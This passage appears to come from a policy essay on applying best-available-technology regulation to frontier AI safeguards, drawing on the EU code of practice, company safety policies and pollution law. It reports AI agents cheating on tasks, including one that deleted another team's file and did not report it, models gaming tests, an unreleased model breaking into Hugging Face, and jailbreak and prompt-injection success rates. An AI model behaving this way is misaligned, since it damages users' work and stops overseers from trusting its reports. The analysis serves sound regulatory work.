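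But open-ended wording tightens only if somebody with authority is watching the field, and the code appoints nobody to declare that a new method has become the state of the art. Each developer does its own assessment, so a company that thinks last year's tests are still good enough can write that down and carry on until an official objects. The independent experts who led the drafting of this part of the code seem to have seen the danger. When the Commission published the code, they asked for it to be reviewed regularly, perhaps every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. They also wanted the AI Office to set up a unit to follow developments at the frontier, because nobody had that job.

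### Promises to match a competitor

Anthropic has made a voluntary version of the same promise, called "general upleveling", in Appendix A of version 3.4 of its policy. If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has introduced a safeguard significantly better than its own, and it could introduce that safeguard at comparable or lower effort or cost, it promises "a significant effort to meet or exceed that performance standard". It adds that it "will not necessarily delay AI development and deployment" to do so.

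The cost condition resembles a BAT rule's test of whether a company can bear the cost, but it is easier to escape. Suppose a competitor runs a new filter for $10 million a year, and the same filter would cost Anthropic $15 million because its systems work differently. This clause would not require Anthropic to adopt the filter, even if it could easily afford to, whereas a regulator applying a BAT rule would consider what the company can afford.

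In August 2026, after one of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI announced new monitoring that reads signals inside a model at every token (roughly, every word or part of a word) and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that this adds about 20% to the computing needed and that OpenAI now requires it for reinforcement learning on its most capable models. If Anthropic's own monitoring were clearly worse, the clause would oblige it to try to catch up, but outsiders can't tell whether it is worse or, therefore, whether the clause applies.

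Two other commitments in the appendix do include delay. If Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay until it can.

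"Highly capable" is meant to correspond to the company's threshold for automated AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a 10 November filing in which Anthropic said it had determined that it had met this threshold. The company based that on what it expects from future models. In a report dated a day earlier, it said its newest released model had probably not met the threshold. So Anthropic may be close to having a highly capable model as the appendix defines one. But the duty to delay also depends on its competitors. With OpenAI and Google close behind, Anthropic would struggle to find clear evidence that it is the only company with such a model, and a single careless competitor is enough to release it from the other commitment.

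Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that at the end of the month Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models anyway, so that safety and security measures could keep up. The pause went further than "general upleveling" requires, but the policy leaves Anthropic free to pause or resume whenever it sees fit.

Anthropic's chief executive thinks competition for staff can achieve much of what a formal ratchet would. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking recruits who joined because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they had turned down why. After a few did, Amodei writes, those companies almost always became more interested in the practice. Amodei calls this the "Race to the Top" and says it works best for the company in the lead. The mechanism is plausible, but the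 evidence is one executive's account of their own company's influence. It should work better for practices that researchers can see and admire than for dull ones such as limiting which employees can copy a model's weights.

### Old power stations and released models

A tighter limit achieves less if it applies only to what is built after it takes effect. The Clean Air Act of 1970 set strict national limits for new power stations and left most existing ones to the states, partly because fitting controls to an old plant costs more than building them into a new one. Many in Congress expected the old plants to close before long. Instead, the limits made new plants more expensive, which gave owners a reason to keep the old ones running.

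In a hypothetical case, an old power station emits 20 units of pollution a year, and a new one would emit 4. The government tightens the limit for new stations from 4 units to 2. If the owner replaces the station immediately, the tighter limit prevents 80 units of pollution over 40 years. But each year the owner delays adds 18 units, because the old station emits 20 instead of 2. If the delay lasts more than about four and a half years, total pollution over the 40 years is higher than if the owner had replaced the station immediately under the 4-unit limit.

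Something like this happened, although the size of the effect is uncertain. Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue estimated in *Differential Environmental Regulation* (1993) that stricter rules for new plants had raised the average age of American utilities' generating equipment by about three years. Congress had also required old plants to meet modern standards if major changes raised their emissions. This led to long disputes over what counted as routine maintenance, and in 1999 the government sued several utilities, alleging that they had done major rebuilding and called it routine maintenance.

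There is little reason to copy this exemption for an AI model that runs on its developer's own computers. The developer can put a new filter in front of every model it hosts, old or new, without rebuilding anything, or it can retire the old ones. The AI Act gives developers of general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European code also requires developers to keep reassessing risks after release and to recall unsafe models.

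Limits are much harder to tighten for models with downloadable weights. Once people have copied the weights, the developer can't add a filter to their copies, and a recall works only if they choose to comply. Users can also train away a model's refusals. The code reflects part of this, since a developer's duty to protect the weights from theft ends when it makes them public. Tightening the limit later can change what the developer releases next, but not the copies already in circulation.

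Unlike an old power station, a downloaded model doesn't wear out, and it may become more dangerous if other people find better tools to use with it. Stricter safeguards on new models would also give anyone with bad intentions a reason to go back to an older one, much as strict limits on new power stations kept old ones running. The danger may still fall over time if software makers fix the weaknesses that the model can exploit, or if governments get better at stopping epidemics. But a regulator can't count on that, and it can enforce a limit on an open model only before release. It would have to set that limit for the years in which people will use the model, and include safeguards or tests that would otherwise become mandatory only in a later round.

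### When it pays to hide a better method

The discussion so far assumes that better methods come to light, but firms may prefer to hide them because disclosure could tighten the limit. Economists call this the ratchet effect. They first studied it in Soviet factories, where a manager who beat this year's production target could expect a higher one next year.

Weitzman set out the problem in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (1980). A manager earns a bonus for each unit of output above the target, and the planner raises the next target by some fraction of the excess. If b is the bonus per unit, λ that fraction and r the manager's yearly discount rate, one extra unit of output is worth only

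b × r / (r + λ)

to the manager once the later, higher targets are taken into account. With a discount rate of 10% and a planner who adds half of any excess to the target, the manager keeps a sixth of the bonus and loses the rest through tougher targets.

A developer with a better safeguard faces a similar choice. Suppose it finds a filter that would halve its risk for $5 million a year. If it shows the filter to the regulator, it gains some amount G today, for example from customers who value safety. At the next review, T years away, the regulator will tighten the limit, and the developer will have to spend the $5 million every year from then on. It has a financial reason to reveal the filter only if

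G > $5 million / (r × (1 + r)^T)

At a 10% discount rate, today's gain has to exceed about $45 million for honesty to pay if the review is in one year, but only about $23 million if it is in eight. A slower review therefore makes it cheaper for a firm to be honest, and a regulator that reviews sooner to spread new methods quickly may see fewer of them.

*Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1985) shows why the regulator can't easily solve this by promising firms that it won't use what they reveal against them. Once a firm has shown that it can do better at low cost, the regulator is tempted to demand that it do so. The firm knows this in advance, so an efficient firm behaves like an inefficient one unless the regulator offers it a large enough reward at the start.

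Competition weakens the effect. If there is an 80% chance that somebody else will reveal an equally good filter before the review, the tighter limit is probably coming anyway, and the developer in the example needs a gain of only about $9 million. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (2011), by Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, reports a similar result from a laboratory experiment in which people played workers and employers. Workers held back their output when there was no competition, and almost stopped doing so when either side had to compete. The result fits the theory, though the players were not regulated companies.

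How the regulator calculates the limit also matters. If the performance floor is the average of the best five developers' results, an improvement by one of them from 0.4% to 0.2% lowers the floor by only 0.04 percentage points. If the floor is the single best developer's result, the same improvement lowers it by the full 0.2 points. An industry with a handful of developers is likely to need the second kind of floor, under which a leader has the most to lose by showing what it can do.

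A company may still have good reasons to disclose a better method. OpenAI disclosed its costly new monitoring when it badly needed to reassure people after the Hugging Face breach. The worrying case is a developer that has had no accident and whose better method only the regulator would notice.

### Two agreements not to do better

Competition protects against the ratchet effect only if the firms actually compete. Car makers have twice faced accusations that they agreed not to.

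In the early 1960s, California law required new cars to have exhaust-cleaning devices starting about a year after a state board had certified at least two workable ones. This ratchet depended on availability, so car makers had nothing to install as long as no devices existed. In January 1969, the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. It alleged that they had conspired since 1953 to eliminate competition in developing and installing pollution controls. They had agreed to adopt new equipment only on a common date and to share patents without royalties, so no company could profit much from inventing a device first.

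The manufacturers had told California they could not have exhaust controls ready before the 1967 model year. In June 1964 the state certified four devices from outside suppliers, which made controls compulsory for 1966 models. The car makers then found they could equip the 1966 models with their own systems. They settled the case in 1969 without admitting wrongdoing, so the allegations never went to trial. Under the settlement they promised not to agree with one another to delay pollution controls, and they had to license the relevant patents freely.

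In the European case, the companies admitted their part. The European Commission found in July 2021 that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had colluded for more than five years, from 2009 to 2014, over the cleaning of diesel exhaust. Their cars sprayed a fluid called AdBlue into the exhaust to remove nitrogen oxides. More fluid could clean the exhaust better, but it required a bigger tank or more frequent refills. The companies agreed on tank sizes and on how far a car should travel between refills, and they exchanged information about how much fluid it would use. Each could then be confident that no competitor would clean its exhaust much better than the law required. The Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875 million. Daimler paid nothing because it had reported the cartel. The Commission did not find that the companies had agreed to cheat on emissions tests. Volkswagen's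 cheating on those tests was a separate offence.

The German manufacturers faced a fixed numerical limit, so their agreement saved them the cost of competing to go below it. If the Justice Department was right, the American agreement was worth more to its members, because in California it could also postpone the legal requirement. A BAT rule gives companies more to gain from staying silent, and leaves the regulator with less information if they all do.

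California got its devices because outside suppliers had nothing to gain from the delay. AI has some similar outsiders, such as university researchers and companies that sell safeguards, but they usually can't test their methods on the most advanced models without a developer's permission. Competition law also matters if leading developers agree on common limits, as OpenAI has called on them to do. An agreement on a minimum level of protection leaves each company free to do better, but one that also fixes how much each will spend on safeguards, or when it will introduce them, could end up like the agreement on tank sizes.

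### Raising rivals' costs

A tighter limit can also benefit the firm that causes it. In *The Strategic Use of Innovation to Influence Regulatory Standards* (2006), Puller showed that a firm may develop a cleaner technology to get the regulator to tighten the standard, if the tighter standard hurts its competitors more than itself.

Suppose the tighter limit would cost the developer that invented the new filter $5 million a year, and each of its competitors $15 million, because they would have to develop their own versions. Some competitors then raise their prices or withdraw products, which earns the inventor an extra $7 million a year. The tighter limit is worth a net $2 million a year to the inventor, so it will take its filter to the regulator without any other reward.

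A common example is DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, which damage the ozone layer. It came to support international limits on CFCs in the late 1980s, when it was better placed than many competitors to sell substitutes. Scientific evidence and public pressure also pushed it that way, so nobody can say how much the commercial motive contributed.

This incentive depends on the inventor keeping some advantage. Amodei's Race to the Top relies partly on companies publishing their safety methods so that others can adopt them. Publication lowers competitors' costs, which helps a good method spread, but it also removes the profit that might have led a less public-spirited company to invent the method. The American car makers' free exchange of patents had the same drawback.

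A regulator should also be wary of safeguards that firms propose. A firm can raise its rivals' costs by proposing an expensive requirement that it can meet more easily than they can, whether or not the requirement makes anyone safer. For instance, a large developer could recommend a long list of audits that a smaller one can't afford. So the regulator has to check that a proposed safeguard reduces the risk, and by how much, before making other firms adopt it.

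### When a competitor relaxes

Some AI companies have also written clauses that work in the opposite direction and let them weaken their safeguards if a competitor does. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, if the company can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable protection, it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require in that capability area".

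OpenAI can use the clause only if it judges that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm" and publicly acknowledges the change. It must also keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer" and share information to support that claim. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it first appeared.

If five developers' safeguards stop 99%, 98%, 97%, 95% and 80% of dangerous attempts, a BAT rule based on the best performer would pull the other four up towards 99%. If the best four all used a clause like OpenAI's to the full, they could drop to just above 80%. Each would then let through nearly 20 in every 100 attempts, up from between 1 and 5.

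OpenAI's condition about overall risk should prevent the worst of this, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the condition. The condition is also easier to meet than it sounds, because each of the four developers can argue in turn that the weakest model is already part of the baseline. If the fifth developer later repairs its safeguards or goes out of business, the others will still be near 80%, and the clause doesn't require OpenAI to restore the old level.

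The clause may not last. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the whole framework.

Anthropic's earlier policy allowed something similar in a footnote. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic employee, the company had always warned that it might remove key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. That warning was easy to miss beside the firm commitment that opened Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). The current policy states the dependence on competitors in its main text, saying of its industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

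Anthropic defends this with an argument about collective action. If a careful company stops while others carry on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research and to influence the rest. The argument is serious, and it's strongest for a long pause that would make a company lose its place at the frontier. It is much weaker for a filter or security measure that costs a few per cent of revenue, which a company can keep whatever its competitors do. Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

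Public rules can contain the same flaw. The European code's security commitment exempts models weaker than one that is free to download. If one company publishes a powerful model, developers no longer have to guard any weaker model under that commitment, even if they had guarded it carefully before. Stealing a weaker model may then be pointless, at least if the published one is better at everything a thief would want.

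American water law is stricter. Since 1987, a factory renewing its discharge permit has generally been unable to get a looser limit than it had before. Exceptions include a technical mistake by the regulator or a substantial change to the factory, but not a competitor's dirtier discharge.

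## Deciding which AI safety methods are the best available

Every way of tightening a BAT rule requires someone to decide that one method is better than another. People disagree about who should decide this for AI safeguards and what should count as evidence. The European Union has had to face the problem early because its code of practice already requires developers to use the state of the art.

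### The duty in the European code

The glossary of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, grades methods by how advanced they are. It defines "best practice" as what developers of the most capable models accept, at a given time, as the best way to assess and reduce large-scale risks. The "state of the art" is the forefront of the field and "goes beyond best practice".

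Taken literally, this could be impossible to meet. If every developer adopted the best existing test, that test would become best practice, and the state of the art would have to be a better test that nobody has invented. The drafters presumably meant that a developer can't use poor practice across the industry as an excuse, which is sensible.

Developers who sign the code must use at least state-of-the-art methods to test their models, work out how a risk could turn into harm, and estimate the harm's likelihood and severity. Their testers must use equally advanced techniques to bring out everything a model can do, even if it deliberately underperforms. They must also use such techniques to check whether safeguards work as planned, whether people have bypassed them, and how likely the safeguards are to weaken.

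The duty is looser for the safeguards themselves. Measure 5.1 requires "appropriate" safeguards that are robust enough against attack and suit the way the developer releases the model. Under the glossary, best practice can count as appropriate, although a recital adds that developers will often need at least the state of the art.

The code is much more specific about protecting model weights from theft. It lists measures such as a register of every device that stores the weights, encryption with at least 256-bit security, and a check at least every six months on which people and programs have access. A developer may use other measures if they achieve the same objective. This part resembles the reference documents from Seville, probably because computer security is an older field with methods that people already trust.

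Under recital (f), a more efficient method that works at least as well should count as an advance in the state of the art and be considered for wider adoption. Precision also counts under the recital. If two filters each stop 95% of dangerous biology questions, but one blocks 10% of legitimate questions and the other only 1%, the second is better.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting* explains that lawmakers expected technical experts to fill in what "state of the art" means in practice. But the Commission gave the phrase a less demanding meaning in a draft request for AI standards, tying it to "consolidated findings" and noting that it need not include research still at an experimental stage. A test that one laboratory published last month might therefore be state of the art under the code but too immature under the standards request. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI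 Act* (2023) criticises the Commission's definition as vague to the point of being circular, because it doesn't make clear whether standards must follow the state of the art or determine it.

### Taking the decision away from developers

Eder and colleagues argue that the state of the art can go beyond best practice only if someone other than the developers validates it. They would have the wider community of experts, including academics and civil society groups, do this. Anyone could advance the state of the art if the evidence were confirmed, for example by peer review, independent reproduction or structured questioning of experts.

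Suppose five developers all test for weapons knowledge with multiple-choice questions, and a university uses a better test to show that a model which fails the questions can still coach a novice through the laboratory work. If a method counted as the best available only when developers accepted it, the university's test would not qualify until they adopted it. They would have a reason not to adopt it, because it would trigger expensive safeguards more often.

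The memo's three criteria are availability, proportionality and verifiability. A measure is available if developers can feasibly adopt it now. Eder and colleagues would accept partial disclosure of a measure, rather than full publication, where the details could help an attacker.

Proportionality means that no other measure gives more protection for the same burden. Suppose one monitoring system stops 90% of attacks for $5 million a year, another stops 85% for $8 million, and a third stops 97% for $20 million. The $8 million system fails because the $5 million one is cheaper and better. The criterion can't by itself decide between the other two. Much the same choice divided the Supreme Court in the case over fish and cooling water. Under the memo's approach, precaution justifies the more demanding measure where risks are high or uncertain. Since nearly every catastrophic risk from AI is uncertain,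 this would usually favour the $20 million system.

Verifiability means that outsiders can check a developer's claims, with documented methods and reproducible results. This may be the hardest criterion to meet. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) assessed whether an independent checker could use current tools to reproduce the claims that 21 legal and policy instruments call for. It put the European code in its middle category. Outsiders may be able to check some of what developers claim under the code, but not the most serious claims, which are that a model lacks some dangerous property.

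The memo also sets out a procedure and illustrates it with an invented case. Researchers notice that filters miss dangerous requests when a user spreads them over several conversations. A start-up builds a monitor that connects the conversations, then sends its evidence to the AI Office through a secure channel. The office evaluates the monitor against the three criteria, with help from the AI Act's Scientific Panel of independent experts if needed, and announces whether the monitor is now state of the art. A public register would list state-of-the-art methods and restrict access to sensitive details.

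The register could build on *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), which catalogued both established and experimental methods for managing these risks. But the procedure leaves the hardest part, how to evaluate a measure's effectiveness, for later. One of the memo's recommendations is that the AI Office issue guidance on this, and without that guidance neither the start-up nor the office would know what the evidence has to show.

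The AI Office had apparently not adopted the proposal by the summer of 2026. In its questions and answers on the code, last updated on 20 July, the European Commission promises a review at least every two years but mentions no register and no procedure for recognising a new state of the art. A taskforce of the companies that signed the code gives developers some information about it. The unsolved problems that interface listed include the AI Office's capacity and the lack of a mechanism for updating the code.

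### What companies promise

A regulator could start with the simpler question of how much developers would improve if each copied its competitors' best existing practices. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) estimate this in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. They scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

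They also calculated a "peer ceiling" by taking the highest score any company achieved on each criterion. If one company scores 60% and 0% on two equally weighted criteria, and another scores 10% and 50%, each averages 30%, but a company that matched the higher score on each would average 55%. Across all the criteria, the ceiling was 51%.

| Area | Median company | Peer ceiling | Gap (percentage points) |
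|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% | 55 |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% | 33 |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% | 31 |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% | 11 |

A BAT rule based on the ceiling would achieve most in governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. Only Anthropic documented anything like a dedicated executive risk officer, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. Other industries have had such arrangements for decades, so AI companies could copy them quickly. The rule would achieve much less in risk analysis, where even the best practices were weak. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate.

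The target also depends on how a rule defines "best". A rule that required every company to match the best company would set the target at 34%, while one that combined the best practice on each criterion would set it at 51%, which no company has reached. EPA similarly picks the best plants separately for each toxic air pollutant, and companies have complained that no real plant may be among the best for all of them. The objection is weaker for AI governance, since hiring a risk officer doesn't stop a company from using auditors.

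These scores measure what companies commit to in writing, not what they do, so a careful company that promises little scores badly, and a careless one could raise its score by rewriting its framework. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this. They also acknowledge that they scored whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was, and that they had to use their own judgement. Several frameworks, including Anthropic's, have changed since the study. It is good evidence that developers could adopt many more of each other's practices, but it doesn't show whose model is safest.

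### The toxic-air formula applied to cheating

Tests of models' behaviour come closer to what EPA measures at a chimney. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, and it includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test puts each model through 25 scenarios several times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one case, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

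Five of the reported rates are 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Suppose these five models were the whole industry. In a category this small, the section 112 formula averages the best five, which here means all of them:

(0.8 + 4.1 + 8.0 + 50.9 + 62.8) / 5 = 25.3%

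Gemini 4 Neon could then cheat three times as often and still comply. Only the two worst models would have to improve, and if they improved just enough to comply, the industry's average would halve to 12.7%. The formula for new plants, which uses the best performer, would set the limit at 0.8%, and four of the five models would fail.

Gray Swan actually tested 20 models. The seven that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Faisal reports that four OpenAI models came first, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, tied at 4.1%. Two of the OpenAI models scored 0.8% and 1.1%, and the other two must have scored between 0.8% and 4.1%, so the best five models average between 1.5% and 2.8%. No model has changed, but the limit is at least nine times stricter than before because the best five are now a quarter of the group instead of all of it.

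This seems to make the formula work for AI, but it counts models instead of companies. OpenAI made four of the best five models. If one more OpenAI model with a low rate replaced Anthropic's, OpenAI's models alone would set the limit for everyone. A regulator could instead count only each company's best model. For OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, these average 4.3%. Claude Fable 5.2 would meet that limit but fail the one based on the best five models.

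The measurements are also too imprecise for such fine distinctions. Faisal gives Claude Opus 5.5's rate as 4.1% with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the true rate could be well below a limit of 2.8% or nearly three times that limit. Distinguishing a rate of 4.1% from one of 2.8% with ordinary statistical confidence would take roughly a thousand independent runs, and repeating the same 25 scenarios is not the same as trying a thousand different ones. EPA loosens its floors to allow for variation between tests, but the allowance here might have to be larger than the limit itself.

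The best model on one test is also not the best on all of them. Google's newest models were among the most resistant to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document to hijack an agent that reads it. A regulator would therefore need a separate ranking for each danger, as EPA does for each pollutant.

### When tests disagree

Different ways of counting the same behaviour can produce very different results. An American government audit found cheating in 0.3% of the records from Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, and another study found it in 3.4% of successful attempts. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models and found cheating in 37.1% of their successes. The models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, counts cheating with an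 automated monitor and treats its results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases.

The problem is worse for the gravest dangers. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control, and that training may have taught models to game the tests that exist. Risk modelling, which the European code requires to be state of the art, is also still young. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) lists what the field has yet to settle, drawing on a workshop of 22 experts.

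A BAT rule can still work despite some of this, because it only requires ranking the methods. A tester can run the same attacks against two filters, and if one does better on several quite different tests, it is probably the better filter.

Where no good test exists, a regulator can ask experts. Experts surveyed about large-scale AI risks have favoured outside scrutiny, testing models before problems appear, and transparency. Their answers can help a regulator decide which procedures to require. But these measures mostly help people discover a danger, so the answers give little guidance on which filter or monitor would stop it.

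### Safeguards that depend on each other

Ranking safeguards one at a time can mislead, because the value of each may depend on the others. Suppose a filter lets through 10% of attacks and a separate monitor misses 20%. If they fail independently, only 2% of attacks get past both. If the monitor catches only attacks that the filter would have stopped anyway, 10% get past and the monitor adds nothing. A developer that copies a competitor's monitor could get either result.

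Safeguards can also interfere with one another. Under the European code, developers should report such limitations. The code's example is that training a model on examples of bad behaviour may make later instances of that behaviour harder to identify. The same measure can also have opposite effects on different models. When Kouremetis gave 22 models strict instructions not to cheat, the overall cheating rate fell from 33% to 8.5%, but it rose in four of them.

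Each developer already uses one combination of safeguards, so a regulator comparing five developers has five packages to test. It doesn't need to test all 1,023 combinations that ten safeguards can form, which would be impractical. It can rank the packages by results and let the other developers choose how to match the best one, as EPA usually does with treatment equipment. This works well for enforcement, but it is less helpful to a small developer that wants to know which parts of the package to copy, because the overall result doesn't show which parts contributed to it.

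### Attackers who learn

Unlike the energy efficiency of Japan's refrigerators, AI safeguards face many people trying to get around them. In a public competition that Gray Swan held in November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models and broke their safeguards 157,308 times, about 2.8% of attempts.

A low failure rate per attempt gives less protection than it seems to. In Gray Swan's test of safeguards against helping with chemical weapons, a single attempt had a 1.4% chance of getting past the safeguards of GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance with Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, somebody who tried 50 times would have a 51% chance of succeeding at least once against the first model and a 95% chance against the second. Real attackers learn from their failures and share what works, so their chances may rise faster than this.

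The ranking can therefore depend on a developer's other safeguards. If Google locked out every user after five suspicious attempts, an attacker would have about a 25% chance of getting past Gemini 4 Neon's filter, half the chance of getting past GPT-6.2 Astra's with 50 attempts. Neon's weaker filter would then protect better than Astra's stronger one, at least until the attacker opened more accounts.

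A safety method that was the best available in January may be useless by June. The European code partly addresses this by requiring developers to consider the probability that their safeguards will become less effective. A regulator could go further by retesting every listed method against new attacks every few months. Gray Swan's 19 competitions since September 2024 suggest that such frequent testing is practical and that a regulator could recruit plenty of attackers with prize money.

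### Methods too sensitive to publish

If a regulator publishes exactly how the best filter works, it helps other developers copy the filter but also helps attackers evade it. Disclosing test questions involves a similar tradeoff. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data, so a developer with a poor score can't fully examine the questions.

Yet secret evidence is a weak basis for a legal duty. Cotra thinks people can't develop safety standards if they have to rely on opaque judgement. The cement makers won part of their case in 1973 because EPA had not properly answered their criticisms of its test data. An AI developer that had never seen the data behind a rule would have an even stronger complaint.

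Cryptographers have long preferred methods that remain secure when everybody knows how they work, as long as the key stays secret. Some AI safeguards meet that test, such as encrypting a model's weights or requiring two employees to approve any copy. Filters and monitors generally don't, because knowing what they look for helps people evade them.

For methods that disclosure could weaken, the tiered arrangement that Eder and colleagues propose is probably best. Everyone could see which method performed best, by how much and who checked it, while other developers and approved researchers could see enough detail to reproduce it. The EU already restricts access to sensitive factory data in a similar way, but if one recipient carelessly leaked the details of a filter, it could become ineffective for everyone who relies on it.

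### Models that anyone can download

A filter that stops 99% of dangerous requests may be the best available safeguard for a model that runs on its developer's computers, but it is of little use once anyone can download the model's weights. Measure 5.1 allows for this difference.

EPA would handle the difference by putting the two kinds of product in separate subcategories. In Gray Swan's results, the four models with open weights cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs. Because the subcategory has fewer than five models, the formula would average all four, which gives a limit between 23% and 37%. A model that cheated in 20% of runs would comply if it were downloadable, but if it ran behind its developer's servers, its rate would be at least seven times the limit of 1.5% to 2.8%.

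That would be hard to justify, since an agent that deletes another team's files does the same damage whether or not its weights are public. Making the weights downloadable also doesn't in itself make a model cheat more. A tendency to cheat comes largely from training, so the developer could in principle train it out before release, although users might later train it back in.

It seems better to require the same result for all models but let the methods differ. Developers of downloadable models could use techniques that work before release, such as removing dangerous material from the training data, which is one of the code's examples. If no such technique achieved the required result for some danger, the developer could still offer the model through its own servers. Supporters of open models will object that this amounts to a ban on the most capable ones, and in some cases it would. A laxer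 limit for open models would avoid the ban by accepting more risk, and a regulator that chooses one should acknowledge that risk.

### The leaders' influence

The companies with the best safeguards also have the most data about them, the most advanced models to test them on and many of the leading researchers, so they will have a large say in which methods count as best. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* compared companies' documents with the measures in an earlier draft of the code and found relevant passages from at least five companies for most measures. This suggests that the measures are feasible, but also that much of the code asks companies to do what several of them had already described doing.

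A leading company can benefit without distorting any evidence. Based on current results, OpenAI would do well if regulators began with rules on cheating, while Google would prefer them to begin with prompt injection. The testers have interests too. Gray Swan funds its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private tests to AI developers.

The obvious remedy is to let outsiders produce their own evidence, which the code partly does. A developer must normally give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable released models, including the versions with the fewest safeguards. Researchers need those versions because they can't show that a company's filter adds little without seeing how the model behaves with the filter off. The developer may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it usually can't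 delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

But the developer writes the criteria for choosing the evaluators, and the access is for assessing the developer's model. It doesn't clearly extend to a university that wants to test a rival safeguard on that model. If the AI Office wants outsiders to advance the state of the art, it will probably have to arrange that access too.

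### Getting stuck with a weak method

An official list can keep a mediocre method in use for years. Once a regulator lists a filter, companies build their systems around it, auditors learn how to check it, and a developer that uses it can cite the listing in its defence if something goes wrong. Anyone proposing an alternative has to prove it is at least as good, probably on tests that the old filter already passes.

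Those tests may favour the wrong method. Imagine that the listed filter stops 95% of familiar attacks but only 30% of new kinds, while a new monitor stops 80% of both. On a test of familiar attacks, the monitor looks clearly worse. But if a quarter of real attacks are of new kinds, the filter stops about 79% overall and the monitor stops 80%. The monitor's lead grows as attackers replace familiar attacks that no longer work with new kinds.

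Developers who use the same method also share its weaknesses. If five developers use five different filters, a trick that defeats one may not work on the other four. If all five use the listed filter, a trick that defeats one developer's filter probably defeats them all. The industry could therefore become less safe even if the listed filter is better than each of those it replaced.

Recital (f) offers some protection, since it gives credit to any method with equal or better results. Samwald and colleagues also require developers to keep a justification for the methods they rely on and give it to the AI Office on request. An expiry date for every listed method would help more, because without one a listing stays valid when officials do nothing, as many of EPA's old limits have. If a listing lapsed after a year unless the method passed a new round of attacks, the companies relying on it would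 have a strong reason to make sure the tests took place on time, because they could not cite a lapsed listing in their defence.

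## When the best available is not good enough

A developer can install the best available safeguards and still release a model that is too dangerous. If every known safeguard against a risk is weak, a BAT rule requires companies to adopt the strongest of them and then lets them release the model.

Suppose a model without safeguards would add a 2% yearly chance of a disaster, and the best available monitor stops nine attempts in ten, leaving a residual risk of 0.2%. The next model is ten times as dangerous, but nobody has improved the monitor, so the residual risk rises to 2%. The developer complies with the BAT rule with both models, because the rule tightens when safeguards improve but not when models become more dangerous.

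A BAT rule also does not account for how many models are in use or for how long. Suppose ten models each have a 0.4% annual risk of causing a disaster, the best level in the example industry. If they are used for twenty years and fail independently, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.996^200, or 55%. To keep the combined risk to 1% a year, each model would need an annual risk of about 0.1%, a quarter of the best developer's level.

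The usual remedy is to add a test of how much risk remains. Several fields have done this, but they differ on which test should come first and what should happen to an activity that fails.

### Toxic air: technology first, risk later

In 1990, Congress put both tests into the Clean Air Act's rules on toxic air pollution. EPA first sets limits based on what the best performers achieve. Section 112(f) then requires a residual-risk review within eight years to check how much danger remains.

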